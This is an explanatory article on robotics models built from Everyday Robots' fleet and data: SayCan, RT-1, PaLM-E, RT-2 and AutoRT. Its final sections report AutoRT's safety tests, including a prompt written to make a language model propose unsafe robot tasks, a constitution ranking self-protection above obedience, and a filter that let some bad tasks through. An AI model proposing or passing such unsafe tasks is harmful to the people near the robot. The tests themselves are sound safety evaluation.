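# What Everyday Robots left to Google DeepMind: PaLM-E, RT-2, AutoRT and the Gemini Robotics models

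## The Everyday Robots fleet and what passed to Google

Everyday Robots was a project of Alphabet, Google's parent company, to build general-purpose robots that could learn to help people in offices and homes. It began in 2016 inside X, Alphabet's laboratory for long-shot inventions, and closed as a separate unit in early 2023. Google kept the project's one-armed, wheeled robots and a large collection of recordings made on them. Its researchers used both to develop a line of AI models for controlling robots, from PaLM-E and RT-2 in 2023 to the Gemini Robotics models of 2025 and 2026.

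### The robots and their office jobs

The project grew out of Google's acquisition of nine robot companies. In January 2016 the software entrepreneur Hans Peter Brøndmo joined X to work out what to do with their staff and technology, as he recalled in *Inside Google's 7-Year Mission to Give AI a Robot Body* (2024), an essay for Wired. Most useful robots at the time worked in factories and warehouses, often in cages to keep people away. Brøndmo and the head of X, Astro Teller, wanted robots that could work safely among people. They expected this to take a long time and very likely billions of dollars.

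The final machine is a mobile manipulator, meaning a robot arm on a wheeled base. Its single arm has seven joints and a two-fingered gripper. The cameras sit in the robot's head, according to *Everyday Robots*, the X laboratory's page about the finished project.

The project stood out for how its robots got their skills. A policy is the program that turns what a robot senses into its next movement. Engineers can write one by hand, which works well in a factory where nothing moves unexpectedly. Brøndmo's team thought this would never work in a café, so they trained policies through practice, first in simulation and then on real robots. *Introducing the Everyday Robot Project* (Brøndmo, 2019) describes a trial in which robots sorted office waste into landfill, recycling and compost. Tens of thousands of virtual robots practised the job every night. The share of waste in the wrong bin fell from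 20% to under 5%.

Two years later the fleet had grown to more than 100 prototypes working around Google's offices in California. In *Everyday Robots Are (Slowly) Leaving the Lab*, Brøndmo (2021) described them wiping café tables with a squeegee, sorting trash, and opening meeting-room doors to check whether the room needed tidying. A robot could learn to open doors with a 90% success rate after less than a day of practice in the real world. In 2016 the team had needed the equivalent of four months of robot time to teach a simple grasp that worked 75% of the time. This account comes from a project leader's progress notes, and he gave no success rate for the table wiping.

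### SayCan: choosing a step that is useful and possible

A robot with many skills needs a way to choose among them when a person says "I spilled my drink". Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, connected the Everyday Robots machine to PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Their system, SayCan, has a fixed list of skills, each described by a short phrase such as "pick up the sponge". For each skill, the language model gives the probability that its description is the right next line in a plan for the request. A second learned component, the value function, uses the camera image to estimate the probability that the skill would succeed right now. It was trained on attempts scored 1 for success and 0 for failure. Its estimate measures an affordance, or what a robot can do with the objects in front of it, given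 its body and skills. SayCan multiplies the two probabilities, runs the skill with the highest product, adds that skill to the plan and repeats the calculation until "done" has the highest product.

Suppose the person with the spilled drink asks for help while the nearest sponge is five metres away and out of view. The language scores below and the value function's raw output for picking, 0.23, are invented, but the rules for computing affordances come from Ahn and colleagues. They rescaled the picking value so that 0.2 counts as impossible and 0.5 as certain, which turns 0.23 into 0.10. "Find a sponge" means driving to it, so its affordance falls with distance and reaches zero at 100 metres. "Done" always has an affordance of 0.1.

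| Skill | Language model | Affordance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.050 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.285 |
| Done | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.005 |

If the robot used only the language score, it would close its gripper on air. Multiplying that score by the affordance makes it go to the sponge first. Once the sponge is in view, the raw value for picking it up might rise to 0.44, which makes the affordance 0.8, and picking then has the highest combined score.

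Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 requests. In a mock kitchen it chose a correct sequence of skills 84% of the time and completed the job 74% of the time; in a real office kitchen the figures were 81% and 60%. Without the value functions, correct planning in the mock kitchen fell to 67%. The drop was steepest, from 64% to 18%, on eleven requests where the right plan depended on what the robot was already holding or where it stood, which is where the value functions should matter most. Replacing PaLM with a weaker language model, FLAN, cut correct planning to 70%, so a better language model improved the robot's planning without any change to its hardware.

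When the researchers added drawer tasks, SayCan planned all 21 test requests correctly, but the robot completed only a third of them. Only picking used a learned policy. The robot put things down with a scripted motion and drove using a conventional planner that had the objects' locations in advance. PaLM itself received no images. In 2023, PaLM-E addressed this by using a vision-language model (VLM), which takes in images and text and answers in text.

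### RT-1 and its 130,000 recordings

SayCan's picking skill came largely from teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot remotely. Operators with virtual-reality controllers recorded 68,000 demonstrations on 10 robots over 11 months. The researchers also let the robots try tasks on their own, but this was far less efficient, with 276,000 attempts yielding 12,000 successes for the training set.

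For *RT-1*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2022) collected human demonstrations on a larger scale. Over 17 months, they used 13 robots to record about 130,000 episodes (single attempts at a task), and labelled each with the instruction the robot carried out, using 744 different instructions in all. They recorded most episodes in "robot classrooms", rows of partial counters modelled on an office kitchen. Each robot drove itself to a station, software picked the instruction and the arrangement of objects, and an operator standing within sight demonstrated the task. If all 13 robots ran throughout, each averaged fewer than 600 episodes a month, or about twenty a day.

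RT-1 (Robotics Transformer 1) is the policy that the team trained to imitate these demonstrations. It has 35 million parameters, about 1/15,000 as many as PaLM.

1. It takes in the six most recent camera images and the written instruction.
2. An image network, which had already learned from ordinary photographs, processes each picture. A numerical encoding of the instruction adjusts the network's inner layers, so that "pick up the apple" brings out different features from "close the drawer".
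3. The network turns each image into 81 tokens, which are small bundles of numbers. A further stage condenses these to 8, leaving 48 for all six images instead of 486.
4. A transformer, the kind of network behind language models, reads the 48 tokens and puts out eleven values. Seven concern the arm: three for the gripper's position, three for its rotation and one for how far it opens. Three move the base. The last switches between moving the arm, moving the base and stopping.

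The researchers divided the range of each of these movements into 256 equal bins, and RT-1 picks a bin rather than an exact value. If the gripper could move 10 centimetres sideways in one step (an invented figure), each bin would cover about 0.4 millimetres. The bin's number is an action token. All the compression is for speed, because the robot needs a new command three times a second and the model has less than a tenth of a second to compute it.

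RT-1 succeeded 97% of the time on more than 200 instructions from its training set, with the objects in new positions. It succeeded 76% of the time on instructions held out of training, each of which paired a familiar verb with a familiar object in a new combination. If "pick up the apple" was held out, for example, the training set still included other instructions with apples. The researchers count 21 held-out instructions in the paper's main text but list 53 in the appendix. With unfamiliar countertops and kitchens, the success rate fell to 59%.

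The figure of 744 instructions also overstates RT-1's range of skills. Of these, 337 are for moving one object near another, and 713 in all belong to four skills that involve picking, moving or placing objects. Brohan and colleagues acknowledge that RT-1 cannot produce a motion absent from its training data.

Even so, the recordings mattered more than the model. When the team retrained RT-1 on reduced versions of the dataset, its performance fell quickly. "Generalisation" in the table combines tests with unseen instructions, added clutter and new backgrounds.

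| Episodes kept | Instructions kept | Success on seen instructions | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| 51% | 100% | 71% | 50% |
| 22% | 100% | 59% | 29% |
| 97% | 75% | 86% | 54% |

Removing a quarter of the instructions while keeping nearly all the episodes hurt generalisation about as much as removing half the episodes. Brohan and colleagues conclude that the variety of the data matters more than the amount. The overall trend is hard to doubt, although the measurements are noisy. Success on unseen instructions, for example, rose from 52% to 57% when they cut the data from 51% to 37% of the full set.

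In another experiment, relevant to the recordings' usefulness for later projects, the team added 209,000 successful grasps by a different robot, an industrial Kuka arm that had picked objects out of a bin. The Everyday Robots machine then succeeded at bin-picking 39% of the time, up from 22% without the Kuka data, and its success rate on its usual tasks fell by only two points. Training on the Kuka data alone gave 0%, so that data helped only when combined with recordings from the robot being tested.

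Google released RT-1's code, and a model of that size is fairly easy to retrain. But repeating the data collection would take a fleet of robots, operators, kitchens and another year and a half.

### The closure

On January 20, 2023, Alphabet announced that it would lay off about 12,000 people, 6% of its workforce. *Alphabet closes Everyday Robots among layoffs* (Wessling, 2023) summarised Wired's February report that Everyday Robots was one of the few projects to disappear entirely. The unit had more than 200 employees and no product on sale. Robotics experts told Wired that each robot probably cost tens of thousands of dollars. Alphabet's profit fell 21% in 2022, to $60 billion, and its speculative ventures, including Everyday Robots, together lost about $6.1 billion.

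A former employee told Wired that the team had never decided whether it was doing advanced research or building a product. The same person did not see the closure as "a sign of a lack of progress" and thought a useful product was possible within five years. The results from 2022 support the point about progress, even allowing for an insider's possible bias. They give less support to the five-year estimate, because a robot that finishes 60% of its errands in a real kitchen is far from a product customers would pay for.

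In his 2024 essay, quoted in Slashdot's *What a Google Exec Learned After 7 Years Trying to Give AI*, Brøndmo wrote that Google cited overall costs and that everyone involved was shocked. He believed the project was close to succeeding. He was much more cautious about the approach Google's co-founder Larry Page had favoured, in which robots learn everything "end to end", with one trained model turning camera images into movement and no hand-written parts. Axios' *The slow road to smart robots* (2024) quotes him as arguing that getting beyond narrow tasks would take "many, many thousands, maybe even millions of robots" collecting data.

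The rate of twenty episodes per robot per day makes his view easy to understand. Google's researchers have since avoided part of the problem, beginning with RT-2, by starting from models that had already learned from web text and images. In July 2026 Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2, which can control a humanoid robot's whole body, including its fingers, though The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* describes the robots as still slow and clumsy at tasks that need the most dexterity.

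### Google Research or DeepMind?

Accounts of where the assets went appear to conflict. Denise Gamboa, the Everyday Robots spokeswoman, told Wired in February 2023 that some of the technology and part of the team would join existing robotics efforts within Google Research. X says the move was to DeepMind's robotics efforts and took place in January 2023.

A reorganisation probably explains the difference. When Everyday Robots closed, DeepMind was a separate Alphabet subsidiary with its own robotics research, and the group behind SayCan and RT-1 belonged to Google. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, the deep-learning team inside Google Research, to form Google DeepMind. X seems to have combined the earlier date with the name of the later organisation. Brøndmo's statement that the robots and a small number of people "eventually landed at Google DeepMind" fits a move in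 two steps. Carolina Parada's career fits it too. She helped lead both SayCan and RT-1 on the Google side, and Slashdot identified her in July 2026 as Google DeepMind's head of robotics.

Morris (2023) wrote in *Alphabet’s layoffs include robots that cleaned its cafeteria* that the cuts had powered down more than 100 of the robots. At least some were used again. RT-2 came out in July 2023, five months after the news of the closure, and used the same Everyday Robots mobile manipulator as RT-1, according to the survey *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2023). The fleet later collected data under the AutoRT system, and X writes that the hardware continues to support robotics research. Alphabet did not disclose how many of the 200-odd employees would stay.

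Almost none of the recordings and methods had to be transferred to Google. Five of SayCan's 45 authors gave Everyday Robots as their affiliation. Only one of RT-1's 51 did, Alex Herzog, who had built the teleoperation tools for SayCan. Nearly everyone else who had designed the models and collected the data was already at Google when the project closed.

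## PaLM-E and RT-2, from written plans to motor commands

SayCan's language model planned without images of the room. In March 2023, researchers at Google and the Technical University of Berlin released PaLM-E (the E stands for "embodied"), a version of PaLM that takes in images and bases its plans on them. RT-2, which followed in July, can output the robot's movements directly, without a written plan.

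### PaLM-E: pictures in the middle of a sentence

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a long list of numbers called its embedding. PaLM has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens. The rest of the model works only with embeddings, so a picture can be placed among the words if it is first converted into lists of the same length. *PaLM-E* (Driess, Xia and colleagues, 2023) did this conversion in three steps.

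1. A vision transformer, an image network that had already learned to classify photographs, turns the camera image into a series of number lists.
2. These lists may have the wrong length for PaLM. A small learned layer multiplies each one by a matrix and adds a constant, which projects it into the space of word embeddings.
3. The projected lists go into the sentence where the picture belongs. A question might begin "What happened between", continue with one picture, then "and", then a second picture. PaLM processes all of it as a single sequence.

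The projected lists need not match the embedding of any real word. Training adjusts the numbers in the network until the model produces the right text after the picture. The largest version joins the 540-billion-parameter PaLM to a 22-billion-parameter vision transformer, for a total of 562 billion parameters.

PaLM-E's output is still text. To direct the kitchen robot, it takes the person's request, the steps so far and the current camera image, and writes the next step, such as "pick up the sponge". A separate policy, RT-1, turns that step into movement. The process repeats with a new image until PaLM-E writes "terminate". Driess and colleagues trained it for this task on 2,912 sequences from SayCan's runs. Unlike SayCan, PaLM-E has no fixed list or value functions to filter its plans, so it has to learn from its training data and the prompt which skills the robot has.

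### Tests in the kitchen

Driess and colleagues measured two abilities that a planner needs. For affordance prediction, they showed PaLM-E an image and asked whether the robot could carry out a certain skill there. For failure detection, they asked whether a skill had just succeeded. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of positive answers that are right with the share of true cases that the model finds. A perfect score is 1. "Frozen" means that PaLM's parameters stayed fixed and only the part that processes images was trained. All the PaLM-E scores are for a small version with 12 billion parameters.

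| Model | Affordance | Failure detection |
|---|---|---|
| PaLI, a Google VLM with no robot training | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Value function | 0.63 | – |
| Best specialised failure detector | – | 0.89 |
| PaLM-E, this robot's data only, no pretraining | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| PaLM-E, this robot's data only, frozen | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| PaLM-E, mixed data, frozen | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| PaLM-E, mixed data, not frozen | 0.91 | 0.77 |

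PaLM-E judged affordances (what the robot could do) far better than a value function, the kind of component SayCan had used for this. Adding web images, text and recordings from other robots to the training data raised the affordance score further but did not improve failure detection. No single version of the model was best at both tasks. When the researchers also trained PaLM's parameters, failure detection got worse, and about a third of the model's positive answers were wrong.

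There is less evidence on long tasks. *PaLM-E*, a post on Google's research blog (Driess and Florence, 2023), describes a test in which a person asked for a bag of chips. The model planned to find the drawer, open it and take out the bag. When someone put the bag back in the drawer, the model changed its plan to fetch it again. SayCan could not have detected this through its language model. But Driess and colleagues judged the kitchen tasks only qualitatively and gave no success rate, so their results don't show whether PaLM-E completed more errands than SayCan.

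### What mixed training gained and lost

Robot data made up only 8.9% of PaLM-E's training mixture, with 3.1% coming from the mobile manipulator. The clearest evidence that the other data helped comes from a simulation in which a robot must plan how to grasp or stack blocks when other blocks are in the way. With 320 examples of each task, a PaLM-E trained only on this robot's data planned correctly 31% of the time for grasping and 33% for stacking. Training on the full mixture raised those rates to 74% and 75%.

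The gain shrank to two percentage points when robot data was plentiful. With all 96,000 training scenes, the specialised model scored 96% and 93%, and the generalist 98% and 95%. Mixed training therefore seems to make up for missing robot data, which is useful when recordings are as slow to collect as RT-1's. The comparison does not separate the effect of web data from that of the other robots' recordings, because the mixture added both.

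Training on images and robot tasks also reduced the model's language ability, though larger versions lost less. Driess and colleagues compared each PaLM-E with the PaLM inside it on 21 language benchmarks. On tasks that require generating text, the 12-billion-parameter version lost 87% of its original score, an 84-billion-parameter version lost 62%, and the largest lost 4%. On a trivia test, the smallest fell from 48.5% to 10.1% and the largest from 81.4% to 74.6%. On tasks that test understanding, the smallest lost 15% and the largest lost nothing. Freezing PaLM during training prevents the loss, but frozen models sometimes performed poorly on robot tasks.

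### RT-2: a movement as eight numbers

PaLM-E used knowledge from the web only to write the steps of a plan. If a step called for a toy dinosaur, RT-1 still had to find one in the picture, and RT-1 had learned its robot skills from recordings of office-kitchen objects. In *RT-2*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) removed this handover by training a VLM to output motor commands directly. They called the result a vision-language-action model (VLA). They used RT-1's recordings as training data and added no new parameters to the networks.

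An RT-2 command consists of eight numbers. The first determines whether the episode ends. Three more move the gripper, three rotate it, and the last sets how far it opens. RT-2 omits the values RT-1 used to drive the base, so it moves only the arm.

The last seven values use RT-1's system of 256 bins, numbered here from 0 to 255. The program finds the bin for a value by subtracting the lowest possible value, dividing by the width of a bin and rounding down. Suppose the gripper should move 20 millimetres forward and 10 down, turn by 8 degrees and open a quarter of the way. The ranges invented for this example give bins about 0.39 millimetres wide for shifts and a quarter of a degree wide for rotations.

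| Part of the movement | Range | Desired value | Bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | −50 to 50 mm | 20 mm | 179 |
| Sideways | −50 to 50 mm | 0 mm | 128 |
| Up | −50 to 50 mm | −10 mm | 102 |
| Rotation, first axis | −32° to 32° | 0° | 128 |
| Rotation, second axis | −32° to 32° | 0° | 128 |
| Rotation, third axis | −32° to 32° | 8° | 160 |
| Gripper opening | 0 to 100% | 25% | 64 |

The sample commands in the paper all begin with 1, so the complete string is "1 179 128 102 128 128 160 64". (The paper's first sample has only seven numbers, apparently by mistake.) The robot converts the string back into a movement. If it reads each number as the middle of its bin, it moves forward 20.1 millimetres instead of 20, an error too small to matter when picking up a can.

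The model must also be able to write each number as a token. Brohan and colleagues used two VLMs as backbones for RT-2. PaLI-X, which they used in sizes of 5 and 55 billion parameters, already had a token for each whole number up to 1,000. The 12-billion-parameter PaLM-E did not, so they reassigned its 256 least-used tokens to represent the bins.

### Co-fine-tuning and the restricted vocabulary

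Each training example from the robot looks like an ordinary question about a picture. The question is what action the robot should take to carry out an instruction, and the answer is the string of numbers. The model learns to predict that answer one token at a time, as it did with captions.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new data. If the new data consists only of robot movements, the model may lose its ability to recognize a strawberry or a tree. Brohan and colleagues therefore used co-fine-tuning, in which every batch of training examples mixes robot data with the web data from the VLM's original training. They raised the robot data's share to about half for PaLI-X and two thirds for PaLM-E, because the web data, which includes about a billion captioned images, would otherwise have far outnumbered the robot examples.

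RT-2 generates both text and robot actions, so it could in principle answer a robot instruction with the word "apple", which no motor can execute. When the prompt is a robot task, the program lets the model choose only valid action tokens, but for other questions the model can use its full vocabulary. The restriction guarantees a command in the right format, though the movement can still be wrong.

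### Unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms

The team ran about 6,000 trials in all. The main comparison below gives success rates in per cent, with a slash between the easier and harder versions of each test. The easier unfamiliar setting was a kitchen sink, and the harder one was an office desk with monitors.

| Test | RT-1 | RT-2 with PaLI-X (55 billion) | RT-2 with PaLM-E (12 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
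| Instructions from training | 92 | 91 | 93 |
| Unfamiliar objects | 31 / 43 | 70 / 62 | 84 / 76 |
| Unfamiliar backgrounds | 71 / 9 | 96 / 48 | 75 / 71 |
| Unfamiliar settings | 26 / 14 | 63 / 35 | 36 / 33 |
| Average of the unfamiliar tests | 32 | 62 | 62 |

The web knowledge made no difference on familiar instructions but roughly doubled the success rate on everything else, although even RT-2 failed about two thirds of the time at the office desk. The smaller differences are less reliable. RT-1, for example, did better on the "hard" objects than on the "easy" ones. Judging by the instruction lists, this may be because the hard objects only had to be picked up, while six of the ten easy instructions asked the robot to move one object near another. The researchers ran each instruction between one and five times, so the 14-point gap between the two RT-2 models on easy objects is based on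 at most 50 attempts per model and could be chance.

The tie between a model with 12 billion parameters and one with 55 billion is also surprising. Brohan and colleagues disclose one possible reason in a footnote. PaLM-E's original training data included robot images that can resemble those in the tests, although the images were not paired with movements.

The effects of size and training method are easier to judge within the PaLI-X family. A 5-billion-parameter model trained from scratch, without web data, averaged 9% on the unfamiliar tests. RT-1, which is more than a hundred times smaller, averaged 32%, so size alone did not help. Starting from the pretrained VLM and fine-tuning only on robot data raised the 5-billion-parameter model's average to 42%, and co-fine-tuning raised it to 44%. At 55 billion parameters, fine-tuning gave 52% and co-fine-tuning about 62%. Most of RT-2's advantage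 thus came from starting with a pretrained model. Co-fine-tuning, which the paper presents as a key part of the recipe, clearly helped only the larger model.

### Symbols, reasoning and faces

The next tests used instructions that called for things that appear nowhere in the robot recordings. All the models took the tests one after another under the same conditions, with five attempts at each instruction.

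| Test | Example | RT-1 | RT-2 with PaLI-X | RT-2 with PaLM-E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols | Move the Coke can near the 3 | 16% | 82% | 36% |
| Reasoning | Move the banana near the sum of two plus one | 16% | 46% | 43% |
| Recognising people | Move the Coke can to Taylor Swift | 20% | 53% | 43% |

RT-1 had no training that linked celebrities' names to their faces, so some of its successes must have been luck, and presumably some of RT-2's were too. The larger RT-2 is still well ahead in every row. It scored lowest on arithmetic, at 25%, where the PaLM-E version scored 35%. Brohan and colleagues attribute the difference to pretraining, since PaLI-X had learned mostly from images.

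A robot can sometimes succeed without using its instruction if the scene makes the task obvious. *LangForce* (2026) tested this on a newer VLA in simulation. The model succeeded 44.6% of the time across 24 tasks when trained and tested without instructions, compared with 47.8% with them. A robot is less able to pass RT-2's symbol tests this way, because the right movement depends on which symbol the instruction names.

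A columnist describes similar behaviour in DT Next's *Machine learning*, after watching a one-armed robot at Google's offices in Mountain View. When an engineer told it to pick up the extinct animal, it chose a plastic dinosaur over a lion and a whale. This was a single demonstration, but it fits the measured results.

Brohan and colleagues also combined written plans with direct control. They trained the PaLM-E version for a few hundred more steps on examples that put a short plan before the action tokens. Given "I'm hungry", for instance, the model should first write that it will pick the chocolate bar and then write the eight numbers. After this training, the model could choose a rock as an improvised hammer, or an energy drink for someone who was tired. The researchers give examples but no success rate, as with PaLM-E's kitchen errands.

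In all these cases the arm makes movements it had already learned. Brohan and colleagues state that the web data gave the robot no new motions. RT-1's recordings include picking objects up and placing them into receptacles, and web data can teach the model that an empty chip bag is something to throw away. The paper supports a narrower claim than Google's announcement, *Speaking robot*, which presents RT-2 as having an idea of how to throw away trash without being trained for that action. RT-2 did poorly at grasping objects by the handle, wiping with a towel, folding one and using tools. The Everyday Robots machines had wiped café tables with a squeegee two years earlier, so the hardware was capable of wiping. The researchers blame the limited range of skills in the recordings and suggest that videos of people might supply more.

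### A few commands per second

The 55-billion-parameter model was too large to run on a computer on the robot, so the team ran it on Google's AI chips in the cloud, where one copy could serve several robots. It produced one to three commands a second, and the 5-billion-parameter version produced about five. At one command a second, a gripper moving at 10 centimetres a second (an invented speed) would travel 10 centimetres before a new image could correct its course. That rate is tolerable for moving a can across a counter but much too slow for catching a pen that has started to roll. In tests on a tabletop robot, RT-2 pushed a pen off the table.

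Part of the computation comes from attention, in which a transformer compares every piece of its input with every other, so doubling the input quadruples the work. Leal, Choromanski and colleagues (2023), in *SARA-RT*, retrained a 5-billion-parameter RT-2 to use a form of attention whose computation only doubles. This cut one pass through the network from 53.2 to 45.7 milliseconds with almost no change in accuracy. The saving is small compared with the roughly 200 milliseconds per command that Brohan and colleagues had reported for a model of this size. Google DeepMind's *Shaping the future of advanced robotics* (2024) describes the best SARA-RT models as 10.6% more accurate and 14% faster, but the two figures belong to different models. The accuracy gain came from a version that also used a new way of writing movements and three camera images instead of one, both of which add computation.

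VLAs have since become a standard approach. The survey *Toward Unified Robot Learning* (2026) treats them as one of three main components of robot learning, and *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) cites at least nine other surveys about them. But many newer models no longer write movements as text. According to *Act, Think or Abstain* (2026), researchers turned to continuous values because bins limit precision. One such model, π0, generates smooth trajectories at a high rate.

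## AutoRT and its robot constitution

RT-1's recordings had required one operator per robot and came mostly from mock kitchens. In January 2024 Google DeepMind presented AutoRT, a system in which a language model picks tasks for a fleet of robots, so that a few people can collect more varied recordings in ordinary offices. Because the model could propose dangerous tasks, the researchers gave it a robot constitution, a written list of rules to follow when it proposes and checks tasks.

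The robots in *AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024) were almost certainly Everyday Robots machines. The paper does not name their maker, but its description matches the Everyday Robots machine, and the robots ran RT-2, which Google had trained on that machine's recordings. AutoRT used 53 robots, about half of Everyday Robots' 2021 fleet.

### From a destination to a recorded episode

Each robot repeats the same loop.

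1. **Drive.** The robot picks a destination from a map of the objects in the building. The software makes the map once and copies it to every robot.
2. **Describe.** A VLM writes a description of the camera image and names five objects in it.
3. **Propose.** The program has already drawn at random who or what will control the arm: a person, a scripted picking program or RT-2. A language model receives the constitution, the description and a note on what that controller can do, and lists three tasks for the script or ten for the other two.
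4. **Filter.** The language model checks the list under a second prompt, which repeats the rules. It assigns each task to a controller or rejects it with a reason. "Peel the banana" fails because it takes two arms, and "pick up a shadow" because a shadow is not an object.
5. **Act.** The program picks one of the accepted tasks at random, and the robot attempts it and records the episode.
6. **Score.** An image network converts the episode's first and last pictures into a point in a space where similar scenes lie close together. The distance to the nearest of 1,000 clusters is the episode's novelty score.

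The program favours easy objects when choosing where to send the robot. It measures how closely each mapped object resembles a fixed list of familiar things, such as cans and sponges, and rescales the results from 0 for the least similar object to 1 for the most similar. It then raises each score to a power β and picks a destination at random, with probability proportional to the result. For example, if three objects had similarities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, their scores would be 0, 0.5 and 1. With β = 1, the value the researchers used, the robot would drive to the second object a third of the time and to the third object two thirds of the time. With β = 2, those shares would be one fifth and four fifths. A higher β is therefore better for recording particular things, while a lower one gives more variety.

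The script locates an object, moves the gripper to it, closes the fingers and lifts by 25 centimetres. A language model wrote the first draft, which the team had to correct by hand because it missed unusual cases.

AutoRT can only propose tasks involving what its cameras see, which in an office is mostly office supplies. Staff therefore kept a stock of over 100 toys, cans and other objects, scattered some of them around the rooms and swapped them daily. In a small trial, the robot read out each novelty score, and the supervisor rearranged the scene to raise the next score. The rooms ended up with crooked tables, overturned recycling bins and objects on chairs.

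### Seven months in four buildings

The deployment lasted about seven months in four office buildings, with just over 20 robots running at peak times. Starting in a new building took a day. One person supervised three to five robots, or up to eight if the robots stayed in one place. With three robots per supervisor, the program assigned fewer than a third of the episodes to teleoperation, since a person can steer only one arm at a time.

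The last two columns below follow from the episode counts and success rates that Ahn and colleagues report.

| Controller | Episodes | Success rate | Successes | Share of all successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted pick | 73,293 | 21% | about 15,400 | 86% |
| Person | 3,060 | 82% | about 2,500 | 14% |
| RT-2 | 936 | 4.7% | about 44 | 0.2% |

Only about 18,000 of AutoRT's 77,000 episodes succeeded, and most of those repeated the same motion of reaching for something and lifting it. AutoRT collected good examples more slowly than RT-1's operators had, at roughly 2,600 successes a month compared with about 7,600 demonstrations.

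RT-2 failed 19 times out of 20 here, though it had averaged 62% on unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and settings in its own paper. Ahn and colleagues explain that the rooms and objects differed greatly from its training data and that the tasks required navigation, so they ran it less often. The tests in the RT-2 paper were evidently a poor guide to how the model would do in a working office.

### More variety, small gains in skill

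AutoRT's dataset is more varied than RT-1's. It has over 6,650 different instructions, about nine times as many. To measure their variety, the researchers turned each instruction into an embedding of length 1 and averaged the distance between pairs. Unrelated instructions would be at right angles, about 1.414 (√2) apart. The average was 1.073 for RT-1, and for AutoRT it was 1.100 with one VLM describing the scenes and 1.137 with another. Even the higher figure is only about a fifth of the way from RT-1's average to 1.414. The images were also more varied than RT-1's for all three controllers, and most varied in the teleoperated episodes.

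A language model also proposes more sensible tasks than RT-1's method, which combines a verb with an object and produces instructions such as "open keyboard". In a test with 75 tasks per method, 83% of the language model's proposals were feasible, compared with 52% of the verb-object phrases.

To test whether a robot could learn from the recordings, the team retrained RT-1 on an equal mixture of its old data and AutoRT's. They used two kinds of task that RT-1 did badly at.

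| Training data | Picking at different heights | Wiping |
|---|---|---|
| RT-1's data only | 0 of 24 | 1 of 10 |
| With all AutoRT data | 3 of 24 | 3 of 10 |
| With AutoRT's teleoperated data only | 0 of 24 | 2 of 10 |

These gains could easily be luck. If the new data made no difference to picking, there would still be about a 12% chance that the retrained model had all three of the successes in 48 attempts. Ahn and colleagues call the experiment a sanity check and the gains modest. They point out that varied data is harder to learn from because it contains few examples of any one task.

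### Asimov's laws, rearranged for an office

The constitution has nine short rules in four groups.

| Group | Content |
|---|---|
| Foundational | Do not injure a human being. Protect your own existence, unless this conflicts with the rule against injury. Obey people, unless this conflicts with either rule above. |
| Safety | Attempt no tasks involving people, animals or other living things. Leave sharp objects alone. Leave electrical objects alone. |
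| Embodiment | Lift nothing heavier than a book. Attempt nothing that takes two arms. |
| Guidance | Follow the human command, if there is one. |

The guidance rule lets a user steer data collection with a phrase such as "collect gardening tasks". It raised the share of relevant proposals from 28% to 61%, while the share of feasible ones fell from 83% to 77%.

The foundational rules adapt the Three Laws of Robotics from Isaac Asimov's 1942 story *Runaround*. Asimov's first law also forbids a robot to let a person come to harm "through inaction". Ahn and colleagues removed that clause because their robot can do so little, and because they did not want to bias it towards inaction. The second reason is puzzling as printed, since the clause would, if anything, push a robot to intervene. They also reversed Asimov's order by placing self-protection above obedience. They write that their robots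 currently need more protection from people's requests than people need from the robots.

The story shows how much these changes matter. As *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) retells it, a robot on Mercury is ordered to fetch vital fuel but detects danger at the source, and it runs in circles because obedience and self-protection conflict. It stops only when a human enters the same danger and the first law requires a rescue. Under AutoRT's rules, the robot would refuse to fetch the fuel and would have no duty to rescue anyone. Those rules would be poor for a robot on Mercury, but they are reasonable for one that picks up snacks and might otherwise accept a request that breaks its arm.

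### Testing the rules

In ordinary use, the language model proposed 259 tasks across 64 scenes, and the researchers judged 228 of them (88%) safe and feasible. The filter rejected 45 tasks, 28 of them good, and caught only 17 of the 31 bad ones. Of the 214 tasks that remained, 200 (93%) were acceptable. Ahn and colleagues prefer rejecting too much to rejecting too little, and losing 12% of the good tasks matters little when the model can always propose more. The 14 bad tasks that got through are the bigger problem. All of them came up in teleoperation, where the researchers prompted the model for creative and dexterous tasks, and the human operators refused to carry them out.

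A harder test used five scenes with people, sharp objects and lifelike toy animals. The researchers compared three prompts for proposing tasks: one with the constitution, one without it and one written to elicit unsafe tasks. They tested each prompt with no filter, with a filter that lacked the constitution and with a filter that included it. The table gives the share of the remaining tasks that were safe.

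| Filter | Unsafe proposal prompt | Proposals without rules | Proposals with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 of 49 (27%) | 9 of 50 (18%) | 35 of 50 (70%) |
| Without rules | 11 of 43 (26%) | 5 of 34 (15%) | 26 of 39 (67%) |
| With rules | 13 of 15 (87%) | 8 of 14 (57%) | 25 of 30 (83%) |

Without the rules, asking a language model to check its own proposals achieved nothing, even though the prompt still contained worked examples of rejected tasks. For example, the filter without rules assigned a person to cut paper with scissors, a task the filter with rules rejected because scissors are sharp.

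Ahn and colleagues write that the constitution works best when used at both steps. The unsafe prompt followed by the filter with rules produced a slightly higher share of safe tasks, but it left only 13 safe tasks to run, compared with 25 when the rules were used at both steps.

The filter with rules caught 34 of 36 bad tasks from the unsafe prompt and 35 of 41 from the prompt without rules. For proposals made with the rules, the paper reports 26 of 39, which cannot be right because only 15 of those 50 proposals were bad. Five bad tasks remained after filtering, so the filter must have caught 10 of 15, which is also 67%. The lower rate is plausible because the bad tasks a model still proposes when given the rules are mostly ones it cannot detect as violations, and the same model is likely to miss them again when it filters.

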